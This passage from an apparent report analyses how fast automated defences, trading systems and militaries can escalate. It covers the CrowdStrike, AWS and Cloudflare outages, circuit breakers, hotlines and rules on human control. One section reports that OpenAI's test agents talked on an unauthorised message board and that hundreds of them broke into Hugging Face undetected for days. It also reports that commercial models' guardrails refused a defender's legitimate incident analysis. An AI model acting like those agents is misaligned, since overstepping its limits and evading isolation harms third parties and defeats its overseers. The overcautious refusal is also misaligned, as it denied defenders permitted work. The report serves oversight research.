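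The owner of a defence system can decide to remove its human checks without knowing whether a rival has done the same. The Cipher Brief's article asserts that adversaries are moving towards machine speed faster than the United States is, but it gives no example of one that has removed its human checks. A rival that read the article might reasonably conclude that the United States was about to remove its checks, and remove its own first.

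In this example, removing the check benefits an owner only while the advantage of speed exceeds the harm the owner bears from accidents. One remedy is to reduce the harm of being slower. If good backups and a network divided into separate parts reduced the stakes from 3 to 0.5, removing the check would leave each owner half a point worse off. Schelling's protected missiles work for the same reason.

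Another remedy is to make owners pay for the harm their accidents do to other people. If an accident does 4 units of harm in total but only 1 to the owner, the owner will take risks that are not worth taking overall. An agreement to keep the checks could also work, but only if each side could verify it. That would be difficult, because removing a check may only require changing a setting that outsiders cannot see.

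### Three outages in fast automatic systems

CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, have each described in detail how their automatic systems failed without being attacked. The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare systems were defences, while those at AWS were meant to keep its services available. But AWS's health checks worked much like a security loop, because they rated machines as healthy or unhealthy and removed the unhealthy ones. The times below come from CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* region, and Cloudflare (2025).

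| Outage | The automatic process | Time until staff found the cause | Manual step that ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | sensors reported new threats and received new detection rules | at most 78 minutes | withdrawing the update, then repairing machines |
| AWS, October 2025 | programs updated server addresses, and health checks removed servers | 50 minutes for the first fault | restoring addresses, restarting machines, and switching off automatic failover |
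| Cloudflare, November 2025 | a program rebuilt the bot-scoring model's input file every five minutes | about two hours | stopping the program and inserting an old file |

These are the companies' own accounts, so they are probably more reliable about the sequence of events than about whether managers should have prevented it.

CrowdStrike released new sensor software, including the AI models, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. To keep up with attackers, it sent detection rules for the newest attack techniques through a faster channel that skipped those stages.

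At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that checked 21 pieces of information, but its sensors supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier rules and tests had allowed any value for the 21st, so the sensors had never tried to read it. The program that checked new rules was written as if the sensors would supply all 21. When a sensor tried to read the missing piece, it crashed Windows because it ran in the core of the operating system.

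Staff withdrew the rule after 78 minutes. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports that Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected devices, or about 1,800 a second if spread evenly over those 78 minutes. Many of the devices crashed again whenever they restarted, before they could fetch the corrected file, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs three days later, and about 99% of its sensors were back online by 29 July.

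The CrowdStrike failure shows how widely a fast defence can spread a single mistake. It was not an escalation, because no crash caused another update, and the AI models did not cause it. CrowdStrike used a separate channel to send the rules out quickly, and had exempted them from the slower process it used for software.

The first fault at AWS did involve automatic processes interfering with each other. DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, uses a huge number of servers. One program regularly writes a plan for which addresses should receive traffic, and several copies of another program put the plans into effect. On the night of 19 October 2025, one of these copies was very late putting an old plan into effect. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but it did not check again.

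Meanwhile, another copy finished applying a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The late copy replaced the newer plan with its old one, which the other copy then deleted as out of date. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, DynamoDB's regional service had no addresses left, and no copy could apply another plan. Like the alert systems in the delay example, the late copy was acting on old information. Engineers found the cause by 12:38 a.m. and restored all the addresses by 2:25.

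A different loop then removed working servers. AWS's health checks test the servers that handle customers' traffic and remove any that fail from service. From about 5:30 a.m., the system was bringing new servers into use before their network connections were ready, so working servers alternately failed and passed the tests. These changes overloaded the health-check system and delayed its tests. The delays triggered an automatic failover, which took more capacity out of service.

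AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. To restore the service, engineers had to switch off the automatic failover that was meant to protect it. They did so at 9:36, and the healthy equipment came back into use.

Removing servers can also make the remaining ones fail. Suppose ten servers each run at 70% of their capacity. If the health checks remove three, the other seven run at 100%. Removing a fourth gives the other six about 117% of the work they can handle, so they slow down and may start failing the checks too. AWS reported errors where too little capacity was left, but did not say whether the overload led to further removals.

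Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, uses a model to score how likely each visit is to come from a bot. The model relies on a file of traits, which a program rebuilds every five minutes and sends to the whole network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused the program to list many traits more than once. The software normally used about 60 traits and could handle up to 200. The new file exceeded that limit, the software failed, and people trying to visit websites saw error pages.

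Engineers were introducing the database change gradually, so some rounds produced a good file and others a bad one, and the network recovered and failed again several times. Staff suspected a large attack, especially as Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, happened to go down at the same time. They tried limiting accounts and changing how traffic flowed. By 13:37 UTC, about two hours after the first errors, they were confident that the file was responsible. They stopped the program at 14:24, after about 35 rounds, and had most traffic flowing again by 14:30.

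Customers on an older version of the software saw no error pages, but every visitor to their sites got a bot score of zero, so sites with rules for blocking bots would have turned away large numbers of real people. This is the clearest closed loop of the three cases because a faulty score led directly to a response.

### When the trouble outlasts its cause

AWS's outage continued for nearly 12 hours after engineers had restored the missing addresses. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, a 2021 paper by Nathan Bronson and three co-authors, describes this kind of problem. In a metastable failure, a brief trigger pushes a system into a bad state, and the system's own behaviour keeps it there after the trigger has gone. That behaviour is often an attempt to recover, such as retrying failed requests.

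Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and its users send 60. If a request fails, the user's software tries twice more. During a short network fault every request fails, so the server soon faces 180 attempts a second. When the fault ends, the server still can't keep up. It works through a growing queue of requests whose senders have already given up and tried again. Every request still fails, so the users' software keeps making 180 attempts a second.

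To end the overload, staff have to stop the retries or cut new requests to below about 33 a second, so that the server can handle three attempts at each. If there had been fewer than 33 a second from the start, the server would have recovered by itself. At 60 a second, it worked well until something disturbed it, so the danger is hard to notice in normal operation. Owners also have a good reason to run servers at that load, because idle capacity costs money.

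The same thing happened at AWS that night. The program that manages the physical servers needs a lease, or temporary claim, on each one to start new work there, and it has to keep renewing these leases. Many ran out while the database was unavailable. At 2:25 a.m. the program began to renew them, but there were so many that its attempts timed out and it had to queue them again. AWS calls this "congestive collapse".

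AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several remedies first. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting new work and restarting some of the program's machines, which cleared the queue. All the leases were in place by 5:28. The network system then had its own backlog, which led to the health-check problems.

Bronson and his co-authors point out that people often blame a metastable failure on its trigger, when the more important cause is the loop that sustains it. Fixing only the last trigger doesn't help much, because the next one will probably be different. Stopping a false alarm may not be enough either. If isolating one laptop has caused forty machines to keep retrying, and another product is isolating them for it, reconnecting the laptop may not stop the retries and isolations. The gain in a loop like this can be below 1 for a small disturbance and above 1 for a large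 one, so years of small incidents that died out would not show that the loop was safe.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is good evidence about how quickly people notice what automated systems are doing. OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to its premises for a total of six days, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI could redact the report, but Wijk and colleagues state that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

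Greenblatt's (2026) summary gives the period as 7 to 13 July and the number of agents as about 1,200. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages, and 700 agents took part in the attack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July.

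Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, says the company found on 20 July that the agents were probably its own. The attack had ended a week earlier. OpenAI made its finding public the next day, 21 July, according to the dates in SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

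The agents worked fast, but the attack lasted long enough for people to intervene. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Even 20,000 actions in two days would be about one every nine seconds, too many for anyone to approve individually. OpenAI still had days to stop the whole operation, but it didn't know there was anything to stop. Wiener feared a similar problem when he described an operator who has a working switch but doesn't know when to use it.

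Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the defenders, too, relied largely on AI to detect and analyse the intrusion. The company first tried leading commercial models for the analysis, but Noqta reports that their safety guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company switched to GLM 5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own hardware. The commercial models' guardrails had responded automatically to false alarms, which hindered the people dealing with a real attack.

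Hugging Face's staff used AI to find and understand the intrusion, and none of these accounts describes a counter-attack by the company. The case is therefore evidence of fast attack and AI-assisted defence, but not of two AI systems escalating against each other.

### When a defence strikes back

Unlike containment, which normally affects only the owner's network, a counter-attack affects somebody else's. In *Nature* in 2018, the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi warned that AI systems that respond to cyberattacks on their own could start exchanges that escalate into conventional war. They urged states to agree on which targets are legitimate and what counts as a proportionate response.

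An automatic counter-attack can also hit the wrong target, because attackers usually hide behind other people's computers. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, told *Wired* that the US National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind that could block attacks and retaliate without human involvement. He feared that someone in China could make an attack seem to come from Russia, and that the United States might then retaliate against a Russian hospital. The agency has not publicly confirmed his account, but any program that retaliates automatically would face the same risk of misidentifying the attacker.

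However, many scholars have found that cyber operations between states rarely escalate. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness studied 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011 and found cyber conflict, mostly of low severity, in only 20. Jacquelyn Schneider examined American war games and found that players hesitated to answer cyberattacks with military force. In a survey experiment, she and Sarah Kreps found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with similar effects.

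Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan attribute some of this restraint to the limits of cyber weapons. Attackers may need months to get into a valuable network, can't be sure what their attack will achieve, and may lose their access by using it. A state can also keep quiet about an attack the public never saw.

Even an attack that escaped its makers' control did not start a wider war. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine that spread by itself to companies around the world. American officials estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The United States and its allies responded months later, mainly with public accusations and sanctions. Cyber operations can also replace more violent ones. After President Trump called off the air strike on Iran in June 2019, American forces reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead.

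This is strong evidence about conflicts in which people choose the response, but weaker evidence about automatic counter-attack, which would remove the decision at which escalation has usually stopped. AI could also make access less scarce. The Cipher Brief cites the security researcher Sean Heelan's view that a capable state's supply of exploits now depends on how much AI computation it can use rather than how many skilled hackers it can recruit. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argued in 2020 that cyber operations may relieve pressure in calm periods but make an acute crisis more dangerous. If they are right, the record of calmer years is a poor guide to such a crisis.

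### Has one AI defender escalated against another?

There is no publicly documented case of one AI defender escalating against another. The closest test was a 2016 contest in Las Vegas run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which seven automatic systems attacked one another's software while defending their own. They competed on a closed network in timed rounds, so a fast system could not push the others to respond faster.

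This lack of cases is partly reassuring, because most commercial defences isolate their owners' machines and don't attack anyone else's. But two defences could escalate inside one company, as in the example of the forty isolated machines. The company might well record this as an ordinary outage, since each vendor would have only its own product's logs. AWS's engineers ran all the programs involved in their first fault, but still needed 50 minutes to find out what had gone wrong between two copies of one program.

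## What can stop an escalating loop, and how well does it work?

Some measures stop the loop. AWS's engineers ended part of their outage by switching off an automatic failover, and a five-second pause in trading probably ended the fall in futures prices in May 2010. Other measures leave the loop running but weaken it, slow it down or limit the damage it can do.

| Brake | What it changes | Example | Main weakness |
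|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | cuts the loop | an exchange stops all trading | restarting can cause new trouble |
| Rate limit or staged roll-out | lowers the loop gain | a server may isolate 50 machines an hour | correct responses slow down too |
| Deliberate delay | gives people time | a bank holds a payment until the customer replies | the information gets older |
| Reversible response | lowers the cost of an error | a server isolates a laptop instead of erasing it | the reversal may come too late |
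| Independent sensor | catches mistakes that one source would spread | satellites and radars must both detect a missile | a second reading takes time |
| Limit on authority | caps the worst case | a drone may jam but not shoot | the owner may lose to a real attack |

A rate limit can keep an escalating loop from speeding up without ending it. Suppose that each machine a server isolates leads it to isolate 1.2 more in the next round, and that the owner allows ten isolations per round. Five isolations would still grow to six and then about seven. Once the number reached ten, each later round would call for 12 isolations and the limit would hold it to ten. With a round every two seconds, a company with 1,000 machines would still be offline in under four minutes. A limit of 50 an hour would stretch this to 20 hours, which would give staff time to notice the loop and stop it themselves.

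Staged roll-outs work in a similar way. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty rule to only 1% of the 8.5 million devices it crashed, and waited two hours, staff would have caught the error after about 85,000 crashes. CrowdStrike has since begun sending such rules in stages. The drawback is that most customers wait longer for protection against a new attack.

A deliberate delay helps only if the system takes a new reading before it acts. If a server waits ten minutes for an analyst and then responds to the original score, the delay can make a stable loop unstable. One of AWS's programs did this when it acted on its out-of-date plan.

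Owners can also make responses expire. If an isolated laptop goes back online after an hour unless an analyst renews the isolation, the number of isolated machines tends to fall by itself, an effect like that of the restraint term in Richardson's equations. An intruder who knows this can wait an hour, so expiry suits doubtful alarms better than confirmed ones.

### Price bands and order checks

Stock markets have used these brakes the most and kept the best records of the results. After the penny trades of May 2010, US exchanges began to pause trading in any large company's shares if the price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 they started replacing this rule with price bands, a system called limit up-limit down. The system is meant to prevent trades in individual shares outside the bands, with trading pauses as a further step (SEC 2013).

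For a large company, the band usually extends 5% either side of the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $100, nobody can trade the share below $95. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A share can still lose half its value in a day, but only in steps, and a momentary lack of buyers can't drop its price to a penny. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made the system permanent.

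Pre-trade risk checks apply to one firm's orders before they reach an exchange, whereas price bands respond to the combined activity of all traders. In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule that requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be errors. Knight Capital's disaster happened about a year after the rule took effect. According to the SEC's order, the account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million.

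Firms rarely publicise orders that their software blocked, so it is hard to know how often these checks succeed. They partly succeeded in May 2022, when a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up window had listed the warnings, but the trader could dismiss it without scrolling through them all. A fixed limit on order size would have blocked the whole order whether or not the trader read the warnings.

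### The four halts of March 2020

A separate rule stops trading across the whole US stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The market reached the 7% limit four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic.

| Date | Start of the halt | Index at the close, compared with the previous day |
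|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | down 5.2% |

These figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The report concludes that the halts "worked as intended" and seem to have calmed the market without causing harm. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time. All the shares in the index were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and the second-to-second swings in quoted prices soon settled to the level of other days that spring.

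The group consisted of representatives of the exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that regulates brokers, with advisers from large financial firms, so it was largely judging its own members' system. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading resumed, but trading volume also rose, and buyers returned to the shares that had fallen most.

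The halts didn't keep prices up, since the index still closed down more than 7% on three of the four days. This doesn't mean the halts failed, because investors had good reasons to sell that a 15-minute break could not change. For the same reason, March 2020 is only moderate evidence of how well halts can stop an escalating loop. Nobody knows how much of the selling was a reaction to other selling, or how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

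For each halt in March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index had fallen 7%. The CME, which trades the futures, learned of the halt on that call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. In total, about 4,400 contracts traded during these delays. The delay was acceptable in March 2020, but a manual halt that took a minute would have been too slow in May 2010, when futures fell 1.7% in the last 15 seconds before the pause.

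### The halts of 24 August 2015

Trading halts in individual securities worsened the disruption in US markets on the morning of Monday 24 August 2015. The markets opened after heavy selling in Asia. The SEC staff research note *Equity Market Volatility* reports that shares in more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell at least 10% below Friday's closing price within 15 minutes.

The price bands set off 1,278 trading halts that day, according to the SEC figures in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that hold a basket of shares and whose own shares trade on an exchange. Trading stopped in 327 of these products, more than three times each on average, while about 80% of all exchange-traded products had no halts.

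Market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell, normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. If the fund becomes too cheap, they buy it and sell those shares. This negative feedback depends on knowing what the shares are worth. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the SEC staff's summary, reports that by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. In the opening minutes, the number of shares of exchange-traded products on offer near the current price was more than 90% below normal.

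With few buyers, a fund's price could quickly reach its limit and trigger a five-minute halt. An auction then restarted trading, but market makers often stayed out of it. SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting* reports that Eric Noll, head of the brokerage Convergex, told an SEC advisory committee that market makers' absence kept the cycle going. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes another speaker who thought some funds were "quickly re-halted" because five minutes was too short for the underlying markets to settle.

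ICI, the fund industry's trade association, argued that the halts had worked but the restarts had failed because each exchange had its own rules for reopening. ICI had an interest in blaming the exchanges instead of its members' funds, but SEC (2017) later approved a modified restart procedure, under which a pause lasts until a security's main exchange has reopened it.

The halts don't explain all of the trouble. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index also swung wildly, although all the shares listed on Nasdaq had opened on time. Sellers were also unusually eager before the first halt. Nobody has measured how much smaller the falls would have been without the halts, so the safer claim is that the halts prolonged the trouble in some funds rather than caused it.

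A market-wide halt might have helped, because it would have stopped funds and shares together instead of stopping some while others kept trading, but it wasn't triggered. The largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 7.8%, and futures on the index fell 7%. The index itself fell only 5.2%, because its publisher was still using Friday's closing prices for companies whose shares had not started trading in New York. In 2021 the Working Group recommended a second, independent calculation of the index. That would catch an arithmetic error, but not old prices if both calculations used them.

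### Rushing to beat the halt

A halt can also change what people do before it begins. Suppose the index is down 6% and a fund manager plans to sell shares over the afternoon. A halt at 7% would lock her out for 15 minutes, so she sells now. If many others do the same, they push the index to 7% and bring about the halt they wanted to avoid. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In January 2016, a new rule in China appears to have sped up the stock market selling it was meant to slow. The rule stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, its first day in force, the fall reached 7% within minutes of the market reopening from the first halt. On 7 January trading lasted less than half an hour, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. The two limits were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the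 first halt had good reason to sell before the second.

Even this case is disputed. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists two studies that used minute-by-minute data from China in 2016, only one of which found a magnet effect. Of the 33 studies in the survey, 21 found the effect, and Sifat and Mohamad call the academic consensus "far from conclusive". The evidence is stronger for shares than for futures. Some studies found a mild opposite effect, in which prices turned back as they approached the limit.

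The main difficulty is that researchers can't see what would have happened without the limit. A share that has fallen 9% on terrible news may well fall 10%, with or without a halt at that level. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices in March 2020 seemed to fall faster as they neared the 7% limit, but either a magnet effect or a worsening panic could explain that. Researchers at the WFE, the exchanges' trade association, used detailed records of trades and quotes and found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. This evidence is more direct, although the researchers' employer has an interest in the result. But three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, so traders had little time to rush.

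The magnet effect requires participants who know where the limit is and would gain by acting before it. An ordinary security server doesn't plan around its own cap on isolations, but armies do plan around limits and may try to take ground in the hours before a ceasefire. Based on one model in Sifat and Mohamad's survey, halts could be made less predictable so that traders can't plan around them. This would be harder between rival states, because each side needs to know in advance when the other will stop.

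### Why rivals find it harder to brake

In theory, one side can stop a loop alone. If two air-defence networks each set their alert level at 1.1 times the other's, each full exchange multiplies the alert level by 1.21. If one of them halves its multiplier to 0.55, that figure drops to about 0.6 and alert levels fall without any agreement between the two sides. American officers did something similar in November 1983 when they chose not to respond to the Soviet alert during Able Archer. But the side that holds back takes all the risk that the threat is real, so each would prefer the other to do it.

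Pausing alone can also make matters worse if it removes a restraint. The trading firms that withdrew in May 2010 included many of the buyers who would normally have slowed the fall in prices. A country that switches off its surveillance drones during a crisis loses some of the sensors that could show an alarm was false. Withdrawing permission to fire while continuing surveillance would be safer.

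An exchange can halt all trading because its members have accepted its authority and must trade through its computers. No authority can halt the forces of both the United States and China, or of both India and Pakistan. The two sides would have to agree on a halt beforehand, and each would need a way to check that the other had complied. Satellites can show whether aircraft have returned to base, but not whether a software setting has been changed.

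The brake also has to work while the system around it is failing. In October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another and took its services offline for about six hours. The company reported that a bug in a program meant to block dangerous commands had let this one through. The outage also disabled many of the tools engineers would have used to fix it, and the engineers needed extra time to get past the physical security at the data centres. A brake shared by rivals would be harder to keep working, because either side might be jamming the other's communications during a crisis.

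### Hotlines and rules for warships

Talking is a more modest way to slow escalation, and states have long experience with it. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. The two governments set up a direct line the next year. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. His message directly addressed the danger Paul Bracken later described.

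A hotline can help stop escalation only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In May 2025, Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart on the fourth day of fighting, and they agreed to stop fighting within hours.

Those hours are the main limitation. A call can keep a clash between machines from becoming a war, but it can't stop a clash that lasts ten seconds. Rules agreed in advance are better suited to fast encounters. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with two Soviet warships in two days, as the navies shadowed and harassed each other. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required their ships to keep clear of each other, announce dangerous exercises, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at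 the other side. Naval officers met every year to discuss violations.

The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success" in 1985, though Soviet ships still deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988. The agreement covers only behaviour that the other side can see, so it shows that rivals can make their forces react less strongly to each other without revealing how those forces make decisions.

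### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents after their presidents met in Washington in September 2026 (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House called it "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence. China's version called them AI incidents. The two governments also agreed to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November.

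The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation at talks in Switzerland in 2024 dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Beijing tends to regard any American proposal for limits as a trap. The newspaper reports that both governments became more interested in talks in 2026, after they were alarmed by the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems.

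InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, says the announcement gave no starting date and didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to share. The channel was still unfinished in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the two countries were establishing it, and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described it as under development.

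For *US, China plan AI incident channel*, VOA asked specialists what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He added that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital.

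Triolo's condition matters because a government can't warn its rival about something it doesn't know. OpenAI didn't find out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. If the attacked servers had been Chinese, Washington would have had nothing to report during the attack. The channel could still have helped afterwards, since China might otherwise have mistaken the intrusion for a deliberate American operation.

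### What the rules require

Several laws, policies and declarations call for human control over some automated systems. Most are not legally binding, and the strictest does not apply yet.

| Rule | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy since 2012, revised in 2023 | commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force |
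| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | political declaration | people control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | recommendation | people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems |
| Review conference on conventional weapons, November 2026 | two-year mandate for experts | none yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | law, with its duties postponed | people can oversee, override and stop high-risk AI systems |

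Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but exempts some defences that a crew supervises. It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons may be about to change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare may also require completely autonomous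 systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the report, adds that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy. It is unclear whether a revised directive exists.

The Biden-Xi statement affirmed only the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the American summary of the meeting. That is narrower than people often suggest. The *Los Angeles Times*, for example, describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Either country could comply and still use AI to detect missiles, summarise the evidence and list the options for its president. The UN resolution covers more of the process, but the General Assembly can't enforce it, and the United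 States and Russia voted against it.

Negotiations over autonomous weapons have moved slowly. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention governing the talks has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

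The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. A ban on unpredictable weapons could matter a great deal for flash wars, depending on how it defines "unpredictable". For example, a drone swarm may behave predictably in every test and become unpredictable only when it meets another country's swarm.

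Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the most detailed of these rules. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The law also requires designers to help them stay aware of automation bias. But an overseer with hundreds of alerts may not know when to press the stop button.

A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including many in policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. Its introductory text also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from one of the main high-risk categories, so Article 14 probably would not apply to software that isolates an office laptop.

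None of these rules covers what happens when systems with different owners react to each other. Article 14 concerns one system and its overseers. Directive 3000.09 comes closest because it requires weapons to work as intended against opponents who adapt, but developers can test only against their guess of how an opponent's software will behave. Two countries could each follow every rule in the table and still have a loop gain above 1 between their forces.

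The market-wide halt in US stock trading is one example of a rule for such interactions. It applies to every US stock exchange at once, whoever owns the programs that trade there. The companies that run the market's shared data feeds test the halt four times a year, and each exchange must take part in at least two of the tests. The Working Group also wanted designated trading firms to join a test every year and confirm that their software could receive the order to stop.
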